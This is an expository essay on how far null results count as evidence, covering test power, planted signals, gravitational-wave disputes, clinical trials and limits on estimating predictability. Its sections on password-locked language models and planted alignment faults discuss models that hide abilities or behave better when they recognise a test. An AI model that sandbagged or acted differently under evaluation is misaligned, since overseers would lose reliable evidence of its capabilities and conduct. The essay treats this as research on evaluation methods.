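Qubits are the quantum counterpart of bits. If a physicist measures all but two qubits in a group, the remaining pair may become entangled, which means that the pair's state cannot be described as two separate states. Qian and Wang (2025), in *Data-Driven Learnability Transition of Measurement-Induced Entanglement*, trained transformers to predict the pair's state from the measurement results for the other qubits. They prepared the qubits with a random sequence of operations called gates, each acting on two qubits. The depth of a sequence is the number of gates divided by the number of qubits.

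They scored the predictions with a measure of uncertainty that is zero for perfect knowledge and about 1.39 for a model that always gives the same uninformative answer. At low depths the transformers succeeded, and the number of measurements they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of qubits. Beyond a depth of about 1.5, the number needed appeared to grow exponentially, and at high depths the uncertainty stayed close to 1.39.

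Qian and Wang checked four ways in which the method might be at fault:

- **Network size.** They tried 15 transformers with between 10,000 and 12.6 million parameters. The largest was never the best, because it overfitted.
- **Optimisation.** They trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of the usual 500. The uncertainty fell almost to zero on the training data but did not fall on new data.
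- **Architecture.** Two very different kinds of network began to fail at about the same depth.
- **Loss function.** Training with another measure of error gave the same pattern.

They conclude that the failure is "physical rather than an artifact of the learning method". Their successes at low depth show that the setup works, and their checks make it unlikely that a small network or a poor choice of loss caused the failure. They also found that a standard method of simulating quantum states began to need exponentially more memory at about the same depth, even when they gave it the exact state. The difficulty is therefore probably not specific to transformers.

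Even so, the signal was present. In the noiseless simulations, the results for the other qubits determine the state of the pair at every depth, and a calculation that starts from the full quantum state can use those results to find the pair's state exactly. The networks failed because they were not given the full quantum state and could not learn enough about it from the data.

More data would eventually help. With 20 qubits, the 18 measured ones have 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations of results. The architecture and optimisation checks used up to 250,000 measurements, about one per combination. With hundreds of measurements per combination, a researcher could estimate the remaining pair's state for each one and store the estimates in a lookup table. This would be impractical for 100 qubits, which fits Qian and Wang's claim that the resources required grow exponentially. But at the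 higher depths they never had enough data to reach their threshold for success, so they estimated the amount required by extending a fitted curve.

A different algorithm might need much less data. At a depth of 2, a 20-qubit state comes from only 40 gates, and 15 numbers are enough to describe each gate, so about 600 numbers and a list of which qubits each gate acted on determine every answer. With unlimited compute, an algorithm could search all such circuits for the one that best fits the measurements, which would probably take far less data than the lookup table. Qian and Wang cite a proof by McGinley that no method can succeed with a polynomial number of measurements without information about how the state was prepared. The proof does not cover a method that uses the fact that there were only 40 gates. This leaves open whether any feasible algorithm could use that fact, and Qian and Wang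 used the same gradient-based training for all three network types they compared.

The check on optimisation is the least convincing of the four. Power and colleagues also saw near-perfect results on the training data and no improvement on new data before their networks grokked. Qian and Wang say that each update used the whole training set, so 2,000 passes were only 2,000 updates. Random gates may well lack the kind of regularity that lets a network grok modular arithmetic, but 2,000 updates are too few to find out whether they do.

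## Why a test's power is hard to measure, and what planted signals can do

Qian and Wang knew that their method could find some signals, because their transformers had succeeded at low depths. Most people with a null result know less than that about their test. The obvious way to measure a test's power is to run it on many cases that contain the signal and count the successes. But if the maize breeder already had a population of plants whose gene readings were known to predict height, they would hardly have needed the test. The difficulty can be put as an argument:

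1. A null result counts against a signal only as far as the test would have found that signal if it were there.
2. Researchers learn how often a test finds a signal from cases known to contain it.
3. Whether any case contains the signal is the question the test is meant to answer.
4. Therefore nobody can measure the test's power directly.

This kind of trap is called a Catch-22, after Joseph Heller's novel about airmen who can escape combat duty only by meeting conditions that rule each other out.

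The opening premise is sound, and it follows from the formula for the probability of a signal after a failure.

Researchers can sometimes work out a test's power without known cases, from how the instrument responds. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. The motion should have shifted a pattern of light and dark fringes by 0.4 of a fringe. Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, a history of null results in physics, calculates that this was about 20 divisions on their measuring screw, and they were recording changes of three or four. Because theory predicted the size of the shift, they did not need to observe a real ether wind to know that they would have noticed one. The breeder has no such theory. The calculation that gave their linear model a power of roughly one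 in ten assumed the size and form of the signal.

Researchers can often find out which cases contain the signal by using a better test. Doctors can find out how many infections a quick test misses by giving the same patients a slower, more reliable one. Electrodes in macaque brains revealed the information about identity that brain scans had missed. When no better test exists, nobody knows which cases contain the signal, and this is also when people most want to know what a null result means.

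So the argument works for a new kind of signal when researchers have neither a better test nor a good theory of how the signal would appear. Even then, it rules out only measuring the test's power directly. Researchers can still measure power on a substitute signal and argue that the result carries over to the real one. Physicists and sociologists have disagreed for decades about how much measurements on a substitute can establish.

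### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. His detector was a massive aluminium bar that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber counted only pulses above a threshold. He attributed about seven pulses a day to gravitational waves, more than 1,000 times the expected rate. He later reported pulses that arrived simultaneously in two detectors 1,000 miles apart, which made his claim credible enough for other groups to build their own bars, but six other experiments detected no waves.

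The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing the physicists in 1972. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2016) traces his main idea, which he later named the experimenter's regress, to a 1975 paper. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves are reaching the Earth. They judge a detector by whether it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether the waves are there. The regress includes the Catch-22 about null results and also applies to successes, since Weber's pulses could equally have come from a faulty detector.

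Franklin answers that physicists can calibrate a detector on a surrogate signal, a known disturbance that stands in for the unknown one. Weber's critics injected short pulses of energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and he admitted that his experiments were twenty times less efficient at detecting them. The difference came from the analysis. Weber's preferred method responded only to changes in the vibration's size, while his critics' method also responded to changes in its timing, or phase.

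Weber replied that real gravitational waves produced longer pulses than his critics expected, and that his method was better at finding those. The critics then applied his method to their own data and still found no waves. Ronald Drever tested his detector with pulses of many shapes and lengths. It was less sensitive to long pulses, but he searched his data for them and found none. In 1974 Drever said that each experiment had a different loophole, so together the experiments closed most of them. He still thought it possible, though difficult, to reconcile all the results.

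Weber had also suggested that a passing wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make his detector more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* describes how Drever's group tested this. For two months they injected pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable. They also injected trains of five equal pulses. If each pulse used up some stored energy, the earliest should have produced a larger signal than the last, but they saw no significant difference.

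These experiments count against Weber's suggestion, but that inference assumes that the bar responds to an injected pulse as it would to a gravitational wave. A determined defender could say that only a real wave releases the energy. Collins makes this objection more generally in a summary of his argument from *Changing Order* (1985), where he says that people can always dispute whether the surrogate force mimics a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the calibration. He denies that this makes Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible.

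Franklin says that nobody raised this objection at the time. In *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he adds that the case was unusual, because in most physics experiments the surrogate's adequacy is not in doubt. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the regress undermines experiments in general. But Franklin thereby concedes that calibration depends on the surrogate being adequate, and the calibration itself cannot establish that.

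Collins and Franklin also disagree about how the dispute ended. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, argues that the critics' results were ambiguous, and that the physicist Richard Garwin broke the deadlock by publishing unambiguous negative statements, which others then followed. Garwin wrote in a letter to Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all". Franklin gives more weight to the evidence, including an error in one of Weber's programs that had produced false coincidences. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) treats the dispute as both social and evidential, which seems right.

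In September 2015, detectors far more sensitive than Weber's bar recorded a gravitational wave from two merging black holes. The critics had been right to reject frequent, powerful pulses of the kind Weber reported, but anyone who took their null results as evidence against gravitational waves in general would have been wrong.

Sometimes a surrogate leaves much less room for dispute. In 1985 the physicist John Simpson reported a new heavy neutrino, which appeared as a slight kink in the energies of electrons from radioactive decay. He estimated that about 3 percent of decays produced it. Five other experiments found no kink that year, but some had to apply a smooth correction to their data, which physicists worried could hide the kink. Later work by supporters put the share nearer 1 percent, which made the kink even easier to miss.

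Franklin describes two attempts to settle the matter. A group at Caltech covered a tenth of its detector with aluminium foil to create an artificial kink, and found it. But the kink was about as large as a 2.5 percent share of heavy neutrinos would produce, so finding it did not clearly show that the detector could find a 1 percent share. A group at Argonne National Laboratory instead mixed a little carbon-14 into its source of sulphur-35. They analysed the data as if the source were pure and measured a contamination of 1.4 percent, close to the 1.34 percent they had calculated while preparing it. The carbon-14 distorted the data more smoothly than a heavy neutrino's kink would, so it was harder to detect. The same method found no heavy neutrinos in the pure source, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points. Collins's objection has much less force here, because the surrogate differed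 from the real signal in a way that made the surrogate harder to find.

### Failed drugs and failed trials

Weber and his critics were arguing about a property that drug regulators call assay sensitivity. An international guideline, published in the United States as FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. For example, patients may have skipped their pills, never had the disease, or improved so much on their own that the drug could add nothing.

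The guideline lists depression, anxiety, dementia and angina among the conditions for which even drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. It recommends giving a third group of patients an established drug, called an active control. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the new drug has probably failed. If neither beats the placebo, the trial probably could not detect an effective drug, so its result is very little evidence about the new one.

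An active control is therefore a case known to contain a signal, but that signal may differ in size from the one being tested for. Suppose a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting the established drug's benefit. It would have about a 37 percent chance of detecting a benefit half as large with the same number of patients in each group. The signals may also differ in kind, as viewpoint and identity did in the macaque brain scans.

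A lack of assay sensitivity does more harm when a company wants to show that its new drug is no worse than an established one. Finding no difference then counts as a success, so a careless trial that blurs the difference between good and bad drugs can make a useless drug look effective. Without a placebo group, regulators have to rely on evidence that similar trials consistently detected the established drug's effect and that this trial was run in the same way.

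### Power calculated from the result

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by calculating a test's power from its own result. They assume that the effect they observed is the true effect, then calculate how often a test of the same size would reach significance. This is called observed power. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) lists 19 journals with articles that recommended power calculations after an experiment, including at least two that asked authors for them.

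Observed power adds nothing to the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. Let z be the observed effect divided by its standard error, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level:

p = 1 − Φ(z)

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

Both depend only on z, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other:

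| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 21% |
| 0.08 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 50% |

In this kind of test, a result that misses significance always has an observed power below 50 percent. Someone who thinks a null result is more convincing when observed power is high would also wrongly treat a p-value of 0.08 as better evidence of no effect than a p-value of 0.50. The breeder's R² of 0.00 gives an observed power of about 5 percent, and would do so even if the breeder had tested a million plants.

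Another method is to choose an effect large enough to matter and calculate the test's power to detect it. This is useful for planning a test, but Hoenig and Heisey show that it can mislead once the data are in. In one of their examples, the observed mean is 2 and its standard error is 1.0255, so the result just misses significance. The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true mean of 4, but the result does not rule out 4, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The observed mean is exactly as far from 4 as from 0, so the data fit both values equally well. A failure at high power is strong evidence against an effect if we know only that the test failed, but we should also use the observed mean when we have it.

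Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) disputes the common belief that power calculations are good before a study and bad after it. It points out that a calculation made in advance is just as uncertain if it relies on an estimated effect. So doing the calculation early does not avoid the Catch-22, because the researcher still has to get the effect size from somewhere.

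Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals instead. But an interval around the breeder's R² of 0.00 describes only the trained model. To learn whether the whole procedure, including the choice of model, would have found a particular signal, the breeder can plant that signal in the data and rerun the procedure.

### A detection curve for the breeder

Suppose the breeder shuffles the heights among the 1,500 plants, which breaks any real connection with the genes, and then adds a signal of known strength to the shuffled heights. They train the linear model on 500 plants, test it on the other 1,000 and record whether R² is significantly above zero. They repeat this 1,000 times at each strength, for two versions of the planted signal: one that is a weighted sum of the gene readings, and one that depends only on products of two readings.

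| Strength of planted signal | Detection rate, weighted sum | Detection rate, products only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9% | under 1% |
| 0.06 | 31% | under 1% |
| 0.08 | 61% | under 1% |
| 0.10 | 83% | under 1% |
| 0.12 | 95% | under 1% |

These are approximate rates for an invented example, calculated under the same assumptions as the breeder's earlier results. The middle column is a detection curve. The real test failed, and it would have detected a linear signal of 0.12 or more at least 95 percent of the time, so the breeder can report 0.12 as an upper limit on the linear signal with 95 percent confidence. The score gives a tighter limit than the failure alone. With a planted linear signal of 0.08, R² would be 0.00 or lower in only about one run in twenty, so the limit falls to about 0.08.

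The breeder would be wrong to report that the whole signal is below 0.08, because the true signal in this example is 0.10. The limit holds only for the linear part. The breeder could have learned this from the right-hand column, which shows that the test cannot find signals in products of genes at any of these strengths, but they would have that column only if they had thought to plant such signals.

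### The blind injection of 2010

Researchers who know they have planted a signal may look harder for it than they would for a real one. The scientists who run LIGO and Virgo, gravitational-wave observatories in the United States and Italy, avoided this by keeping the planted signal secret. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration explains in *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* how a few members could add fake signals to the detectors during a run that ended in October 2010. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not when or how often, and the answer was kept in a sealed envelope.

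On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded what looked like two dense objects spiralling into each other. The teams estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They alerted astronomers, looked for faults, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

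The exercise tested parts of the search that a computer simulation would leave out, including whether hundreds of scientists would accept a real signal or argue it away. It also exposed two errors in the software that created the fake signal. One made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes, and the other put the source in the wrong part of the sky. People who plant signals carelessly may measure their test's power to find something other than what they intended.

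One success is not enough to estimate a detection rate, because at the usual 95 percent confidence it is compatible with a rate as low as 5 percent. The teams also tested their searches with many ordinary simulated signals, which are better suited to drawing a detection curve.

Two searches of the same data gave different results for this signal. According to slides by Hayama (2011), the search designed for merging stars and black holes estimated that noise would produce such an event once in 7,000 years. A more general search for short bursts put the rate at about once in 3.3 years, more often than its detection threshold of once in eight years, so it reported no detection. A search that assumes a particular signal shape can ignore noise that does not fit it, which makes the search more powerful for that shape but less useful for others. The collaboration warned that its first real detection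 might look nothing like the signal in the exercise. That detection turned out to be another merger, but the signal was strong enough that a general search flagged it first.

Planting more forms of signal narrows the gap between planted and natural signals, but no list of forms is complete. For some forms, the detection curve is flat. For example, no feasible test would find a signal that depended on the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, however strong the signal was. The breeder can reasonably ignore that possibility because plants are unlikely to produce such signals, but this is a judgement about biology that the detection curve can't confirm.

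### Planted abilities in language models

When an AI model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, further training and other effort that testers use to bring out an ability. To measure how well it works, they need models with a known ability that the models do not normally show.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly capable language model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the answers of a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the results with the model's performance when it had the password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and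 explaining errors in code.

How much of the hidden performance they recovered depended on the task and the method. Training on a single good example answer was often enough to recover most of it on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the task was to explain errors, training on reference answers left performance well below its full level however many examples they used, probably because the model could not imitate those answers well. Training on examples written by a weaker model, even a large number of them, also fell short of full performance on many tasks.

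Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and needs no example answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors, but did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. It failed completely when the locked model produced random text. A similar problem arises when a network learns parity.

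These models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, so the exact results are weak evidence about current ones. But elicitation worked best when the researchers had good examples, and nobody can write good examples of a task that is beyond human experts. A null result on such a task is therefore weaker evidence than we might expect from the successes on ordinary tasks.

A password lock may also be easier to break than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models could follow a simple rule based on the password, and that they had specifically trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have kept the ability easy to recover. To get some evidence on this, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times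 as many examples as for models locked later. The findings therefore depend less on how the lock was planted, though both methods used a password.

Planted models would show that a purely behavioural test has no power against one kind of concealment. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no such test can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, because the two give the same answer to every question. The theorem applies when the imitation survives elicitation. Password-locked models do not contradict it, because training changes the model and can end the imitation. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating. The proof does not show that any real model could keep up an exact imitation, and an inexact one might be detectable.

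### Planted faults in alignment tests

Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, have a similar problem. If a model passes 97 percent of the scenarios in a safety test, it may rarely misbehave, or the test may rarely detect misbehavior. A 2026 proposal is to measure the test's detection rate by introducing known faults. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they put deliberate errors into a program to see whether its tests catch them.

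For an alignment test, researchers would train a model to have a known fault, such as flattering users or misbehaving only after a certain trigger. They would vary how often the fault appears, perhaps from 5 to 50 percent of conversations, and plot how often the test detects it. Suppose a model flatters users in 5 percent of conversations and the test contains 20 conversations. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one contains flattery. If the test detects the fault only 40 percent of the time, the scoring is probably missing about half of the flattery, and the researchers can look for the reason. If it detects the fault 64 percent of the time, the scoring is fine and the test needs more conversations.

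Faults that engineers plant in a program stay where they are put, but a language model may recognise a test and behave better during it. A detection rate measured on models that behave the same everywhere would then be too high for models that behave better when tested. Researchers can plant this fault too, by training a model to misbehave only when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. But they have to choose which clues the planted model responds to, and a model that learned to recognise tests on its own may use clues they have not noticed.

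## Can an upper limit on predictability be established?

By planting signals, the breeder learns only about the forms of signal they thought to plant. An upper limit on the signal would cover every form, because it would bound how well even the best possible predictor could do.

### What the data alone cannot establish

Suppose every case in a dataset has a serial number, drawn at random from a trillion possibilities, and a target that is 0 or 1. In one world, a single coin toss permanently fixes the target for each serial number. In another, a new coin toss decides the target every time a case comes up. Someone with the full list of targets could predict perfectly in the first world, but nobody could do better than guessing in the second. A researcher with 1,000 cases has about one chance in two million of seeing any serial number twice, and without a repeat the two worlds produce the same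 kind of data.

Suppose a statistical method gives upper limits on the signal that are correct at least 95 percent of the time in any world. The signal in the first world is 0.25 in squared error, so the method can report a limit below 0.25 there at most 5 percent of the time. The data look the same in the second world, so the method will report a limit below 0.25 no more than about 5 percent of the time there too, even though the true signal is zero. This makes the method useless for showing that the signal is absent.

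Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, study estimates of the Bayes error, the share of wrong guesses that the best possible predictor makes, from independent cases whose input is a whole number and whose target is 0 or 1. They prove that for any estimation method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution of inputs and targets for which the method's average error is at least as large as the corresponding number in the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Some methods do reach the right answer eventually, but without further assumptions nobody can say how many cases are enough. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, extend the result to the squared error that R² uses.

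An upper limit is hard to estimate when inputs rarely repeat. Two coin tosses have only four possible combinations, so a researcher with 1,000 cases can average the target for each combination and estimate the signal fairly accurately. But among 1,500 plants, almost certainly no two will share the same twenty precise gene readings, so the researcher can't average over repeated cases.

A similar problem arises if the breeder asks whether the genes help to predict height once soil moisture is known. Statisticians call a test of this question a conditional independence test. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, assume that all three quantities vary continuously and have a joint probability density. If a test's false-positive rate is at most 5 percent for every such distribution in which the genes add nothing, then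 at any sample size its power is at most 5 percent against every distribution in which they add something. Even if such a test never gave a false positive, failing to detect a signal could lower a 50 percent probability that one exists only to about 49 percent.

This is because no two plants have exactly the same soil moisture. The later decimal places of the moisture reading could in principle encode the gene readings. The genes would then add nothing, yet the data could look just like data in which they matter. The breeder could avoid this problem by recording only "wet" or "dry" and testing each group separately, or by knowing exactly how gene activity varies with moisture. If the question didn't involve soil moisture, shuffling the heights would be enough to control the false-positive rate.

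Large amounts of information are also hard to certify. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that report a lower limit on mutual information and are right at least 99 percent of the time for every distribution. With N independent cases, where N is at least 50, such a method has at least a 96 percent chance of reporting no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), whatever the true value.

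Suppose a researcher has a million pairs of strings, each consisting of a random 100-bit string and an exact copy. The mutual information is 100 bits, but the method will almost never certify more than 47, because a million pairs would probably contain no repeats even if all the strings came from a list of 150 trillion, in which case the mutual information would be only about 47 bits. A low certified figure is therefore no evidence that the mutual information is small.

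The last of these theorems concerns a single string of data. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a long string has a short program, someone with that program can predict every digit, so proving that a string hides no simple rule means proving that its complexity is high. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) studies what a system of axioms can prove about complexity. As Calude states the result, for any finitely specified, sound and consistent theory that can formalise arithmetic, there is a constant M such that the theory can never prove that a particular string has a complexity greater than M.

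To see why, suppose a theory could prove that some string needs a program of more than a billion bits. A short program could go through all the theory's proofs, stop at the first such proof and print the string it mentions. That program would need only the theory's rules and the number one billion, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the proof. *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* compares this with Berry's paradox, in which a short phrase names a number that supposedly has no short name.

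Nearly all long strings are complex, because there are too few short programs to produce them. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. We can therefore be confident that a million coin tosses follow no simple rule, but only because we know they were coin tosses.

### What assumptions restore

Smoothness helps because cases with similar inputs can then be treated as repeats. Suppose the breeder pairs each plant with one whose gene readings are very similar, squares the difference in height within each pair, and halves the average of these squares. If plants with similar readings have similar expected heights, nearly all of the difference within pairs is variation that the readings cannot explain. The halved average therefore estimates the Bayes-optimal error without a trained model. In the breeder's units it should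 be near 0.90, which would show the full signal of 0.10, including the part in gene combinations.

Devroye and colleagues prove that a version of this estimate works if the heights are bounded and there is a fixed limit on how fast expected height can change with the readings. With n plants and d inputs, where d is at least 5, the average error is at most a constant times n^(−2/d). For twenty genes, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/10), so the breeder would need about a thousand times as many plants to halve it. The constant depends on the limit on how fast expected height can change, which the breeder doesn't know either.

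A known family of relations can give a sharper answer. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, assume that a fairly simple formula generated the data and that the noise follows a normal distribution. They calculate how much noise makes the true formula impossible to identify by any method. Rearranged, their bound gives the smallest share of the variation that the formula must explain:

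minimum R² = 1 − exp(−[2Δ + (k − 1) ln N] ÷ N)

N is the number of cases and k is the number of parameters in the formula. Δ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probable the formula was than a constant before the data were seen. With k = 3 and Δ = 10, the minimum is about 25 percent of the variation for 100 cases and 3 percent for 1,000. Below that minimum, a constant describes the data more economically than the true formula does. Failing to find a formula in 100 cases is therefore almost no evidence against one that explains 10 percent of the variation. The bound compares the true formula only with a constant, so the real minimum could be higher when other formulas compete too.

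### Repeated measurements and repeated labels

Some experiments can repeat the same inputs exactly. Neuroscientists show a person the same picture several times and treat whatever recurs in the brain's response as the part that a model of the picture could predict. The rest is noise, which sets a noise ceiling on the model's score. For responses averaged over n trials, the highest possible correlation between prediction and recording is

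ceiling = √[s² ÷ (s² + v/n)]

where s² is the variance of the repeatable response across pictures and v is the variance of the noise in one trial. If the noise has three times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is 0.50 for one trial and 0.89 for an average of twelve.

The formula assumes that the repeatable response is the same in every trial and that the noise in different trials is independent. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when these assumptions fail. In one of its datasets, the "trials" are 16 people who watched the same 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock*. Each person's brain may respond in its own consistent way, which a model fitted to that person could learn. The usual estimators treat these differences as noise, so they put the ceiling too low. They put it too high when the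 trials share noise.

For averaged responses, the underestimate of the upper limit shrinks as researchers add trials. For single trials, two common estimators give limits that are too low even with unlimited trials. For a third estimator, researchers train a model to predict one person's recording from other people's, then extrapolate to infinitely many people. This estimate also tends to be too low, which Maier and colleagues suggest may explain why published models often score above their estimated limit.

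They recommend reporting an interval when trials differ in this way. If a model's correlation is 0.40 and the estimated ceiling is 0.50, the true ceiling may be anywhere from 0.50 to 1, so the model has achieved between 40 and 80 percent of what is possible. A researcher who reported only the 80 percent figure might wrongly conclude that little improvement was possible.

Labels from several people can serve the same purpose as repeated trials. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies GoEmotions, a collection of short texts whose readers chose the emotions they thought each text expressed. If the target is the label of a randomly chosen reader, the best predictor always gives the most common label for each text and is wrong whenever that reader chose a different one.

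Estimating how often this happens is difficult with an average of only 3.4 readers per text. Suppose 80 percent of all readers would call a text angry and the rest would call it sad. The lowest possible error is 20 percent. But three readers all agree 52 percent of the time, which makes the error look like zero. Otherwise they split two to one, and it looks like 33 percent. The average estimate is 16 percent, so the text seems more predictable than it is. Statistical corrections can fix this bias, but they require assumptions about how opinions vary between texts.

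Inoshita applied several corrections to the same classifier, which chose among seven categories and was wrong 38.8 percent of the time. The share of its error that seemed irreducible ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the method. A share above 100 percent would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor, so at least that estimate must be wrong. The most cautious estimate put the lowest possible error at 15 percent, which would leave much room for improvement. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33 percent of the classifier's error was irreducible.

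The share of error that appeared irreducible also depended on the classifier. Using one fixed estimate of the lowest possible error, that share was 1.01 for the most accurate of five classifiers, 0.92 for another and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. This is partly because the same minimum is a smaller share of a larger error. A weak classifier can therefore have much room to improve on a task where a better one has little. None of the five was a strong language model by late 2026 standards, so their similar scores are poor evidence that such a model could not do better.

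The limit that either method gives also depends on which inputs are used for prediction. A reader's age might help predict which emotion they choose, and earlier brain activity might help predict a response that varies between viewings of the same picture. Sociologists cannot use repeats for most life outcomes, because they cannot observe the same person going through childhood twice.

### Extending a learning curve

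Another common method is to train a model on larger and larger samples and estimate where its error will stop falling. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu did much to popularise the idea with *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They found that error fell roughly as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They also described a region with too little data, where models do no better than guessing, and a final plateau of irreducible error, which they had not reached in any of their real applications.

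Researchers usually fit a curve of this form:

error = E + A·n^(−α)

Here n is the number of training cases, A and α describe how the error falls as n grows, and E is the estimated plateau. This method assumes that the same curve continues beyond the data and that no other model would reach a lower plateau.

The breeder's linear model shows how both assumptions can fail. Its expected error is about 0.96 + 19.2/n, so E = 0.96 and α = 1. Suppose the breeder's software adds the products of gene readings to the model once there are at least 4,200 plants, or 20 for each of the 210 coefficients. The error is then about 0.90 + 189/n.

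| Training plants | Prediction from the fitted curve | Actual expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 2,000 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 4,000 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 8,000 | 0.962 | 0.924 |
| 16,000 | 0.961 | 0.912 |

The curve fits the first four rows perfectly, so the breeder could not predict the drop from the quality of the fit. At 4,000 plants, the breeder would estimate the whole signal at 0.04 and conclude that more plants were hardly worth buying. If the software never added the products, the curve would keep fitting perfectly, but 0.96 would be the limit only for linear models. A curve drawn against training time can fail in the same way, as when a network groks arithmetic after a long plateau.

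No sample size is large enough to rule out a better predictor without further assumptions. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe an earlier theorem that, for every learning rule, there are distributions on which its error approaches the lowest possible error arbitrarily slowly. A learning curve can still help estimate how much the same procedure would gain from twice as much data, but it provides much weaker evidence about the best possible predictor.

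### Comparing a model with an estimated optimum

Researchers can also try to measure the information in the inputs directly and compare it with what a model has used. When forecasts are scored by −log p, the loss behind V-information, the largest possible gain over a forecast that ignores the inputs is exactly the mutual information between the inputs and the future (Catt, 2026, *On the Limits of Prediction*). For a time series, a single number can describe this limit only if the series is stationary, meaning its statistical pattern doesn't change over time.

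Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, turn this relation into a test of a trained model. The model predicts the next value from the last k values. Let Λ(k) be the amount by which the lowest possible loss would fall if a predictor could see the whole past. The steps are:

1. Estimate the mutual information between past and future for different lengths of past, and work out Λ(k) from how it grows.
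2. Train a model for each k and measure its loss.
3. Subtract Λ(k) from each loss and take the smallest result as the estimated optimum.

Morawski and colleagues conclude that a model whose loss is close to the estimated optimum is near the limit of what the data allow. But their inequality shows only that the true optimum is no higher than the model's loss minus Λ(k). The optimum could be lower if the model makes poor use of the k values it sees.

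The test also depends on the estimate of mutual information, which comes from neural networks trained to detect the relation between past and future. If those networks miss a pattern, the estimated optimum can be too high, and an inadequate model can appear to reach it. Morawski and colleagues tried five such methods on artificial series whose true mutual information they could calculate. For a series with one number at each step, the true value was 0.51 nats and the estimates were between 0.44 and 0.50. When each step had 20 numbers, the true value was about 10 nats and the reported estimates were between 2.8 and 4.4.

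They had more success with an artificial series in which each value depended on the previous five or ten. The estimated Λ(k) fell to almost zero at the correct length, so the method recovered the number of earlier values that each value depended on.

In their other main test, they generated ten million values of +1 or −1. A number J set how strongly each value depended on the one before, and they drew a new J after every block. With blocks of 10,000 values, their best recurrent network had a loss of 0.485, compared with an estimated optimum of 0.372. They took this gap as a sign that the network was predicting poorly.

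However, under the rule that generated the values, even a predictor that knew J in every block would have an average loss of about 0.46. The networks saw at most 19 past values, and by Morawski and colleagues' own approximation, inferring J from 19 values adds about 1/38, or 0.03. A loss of 0.485 was therefore close to the best possible with so little context. The method indicated room for improvement that did not exist. Underestimating the information would have caused the opposite error, hiding improvements that were possible.

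### An audit of clinical predictions

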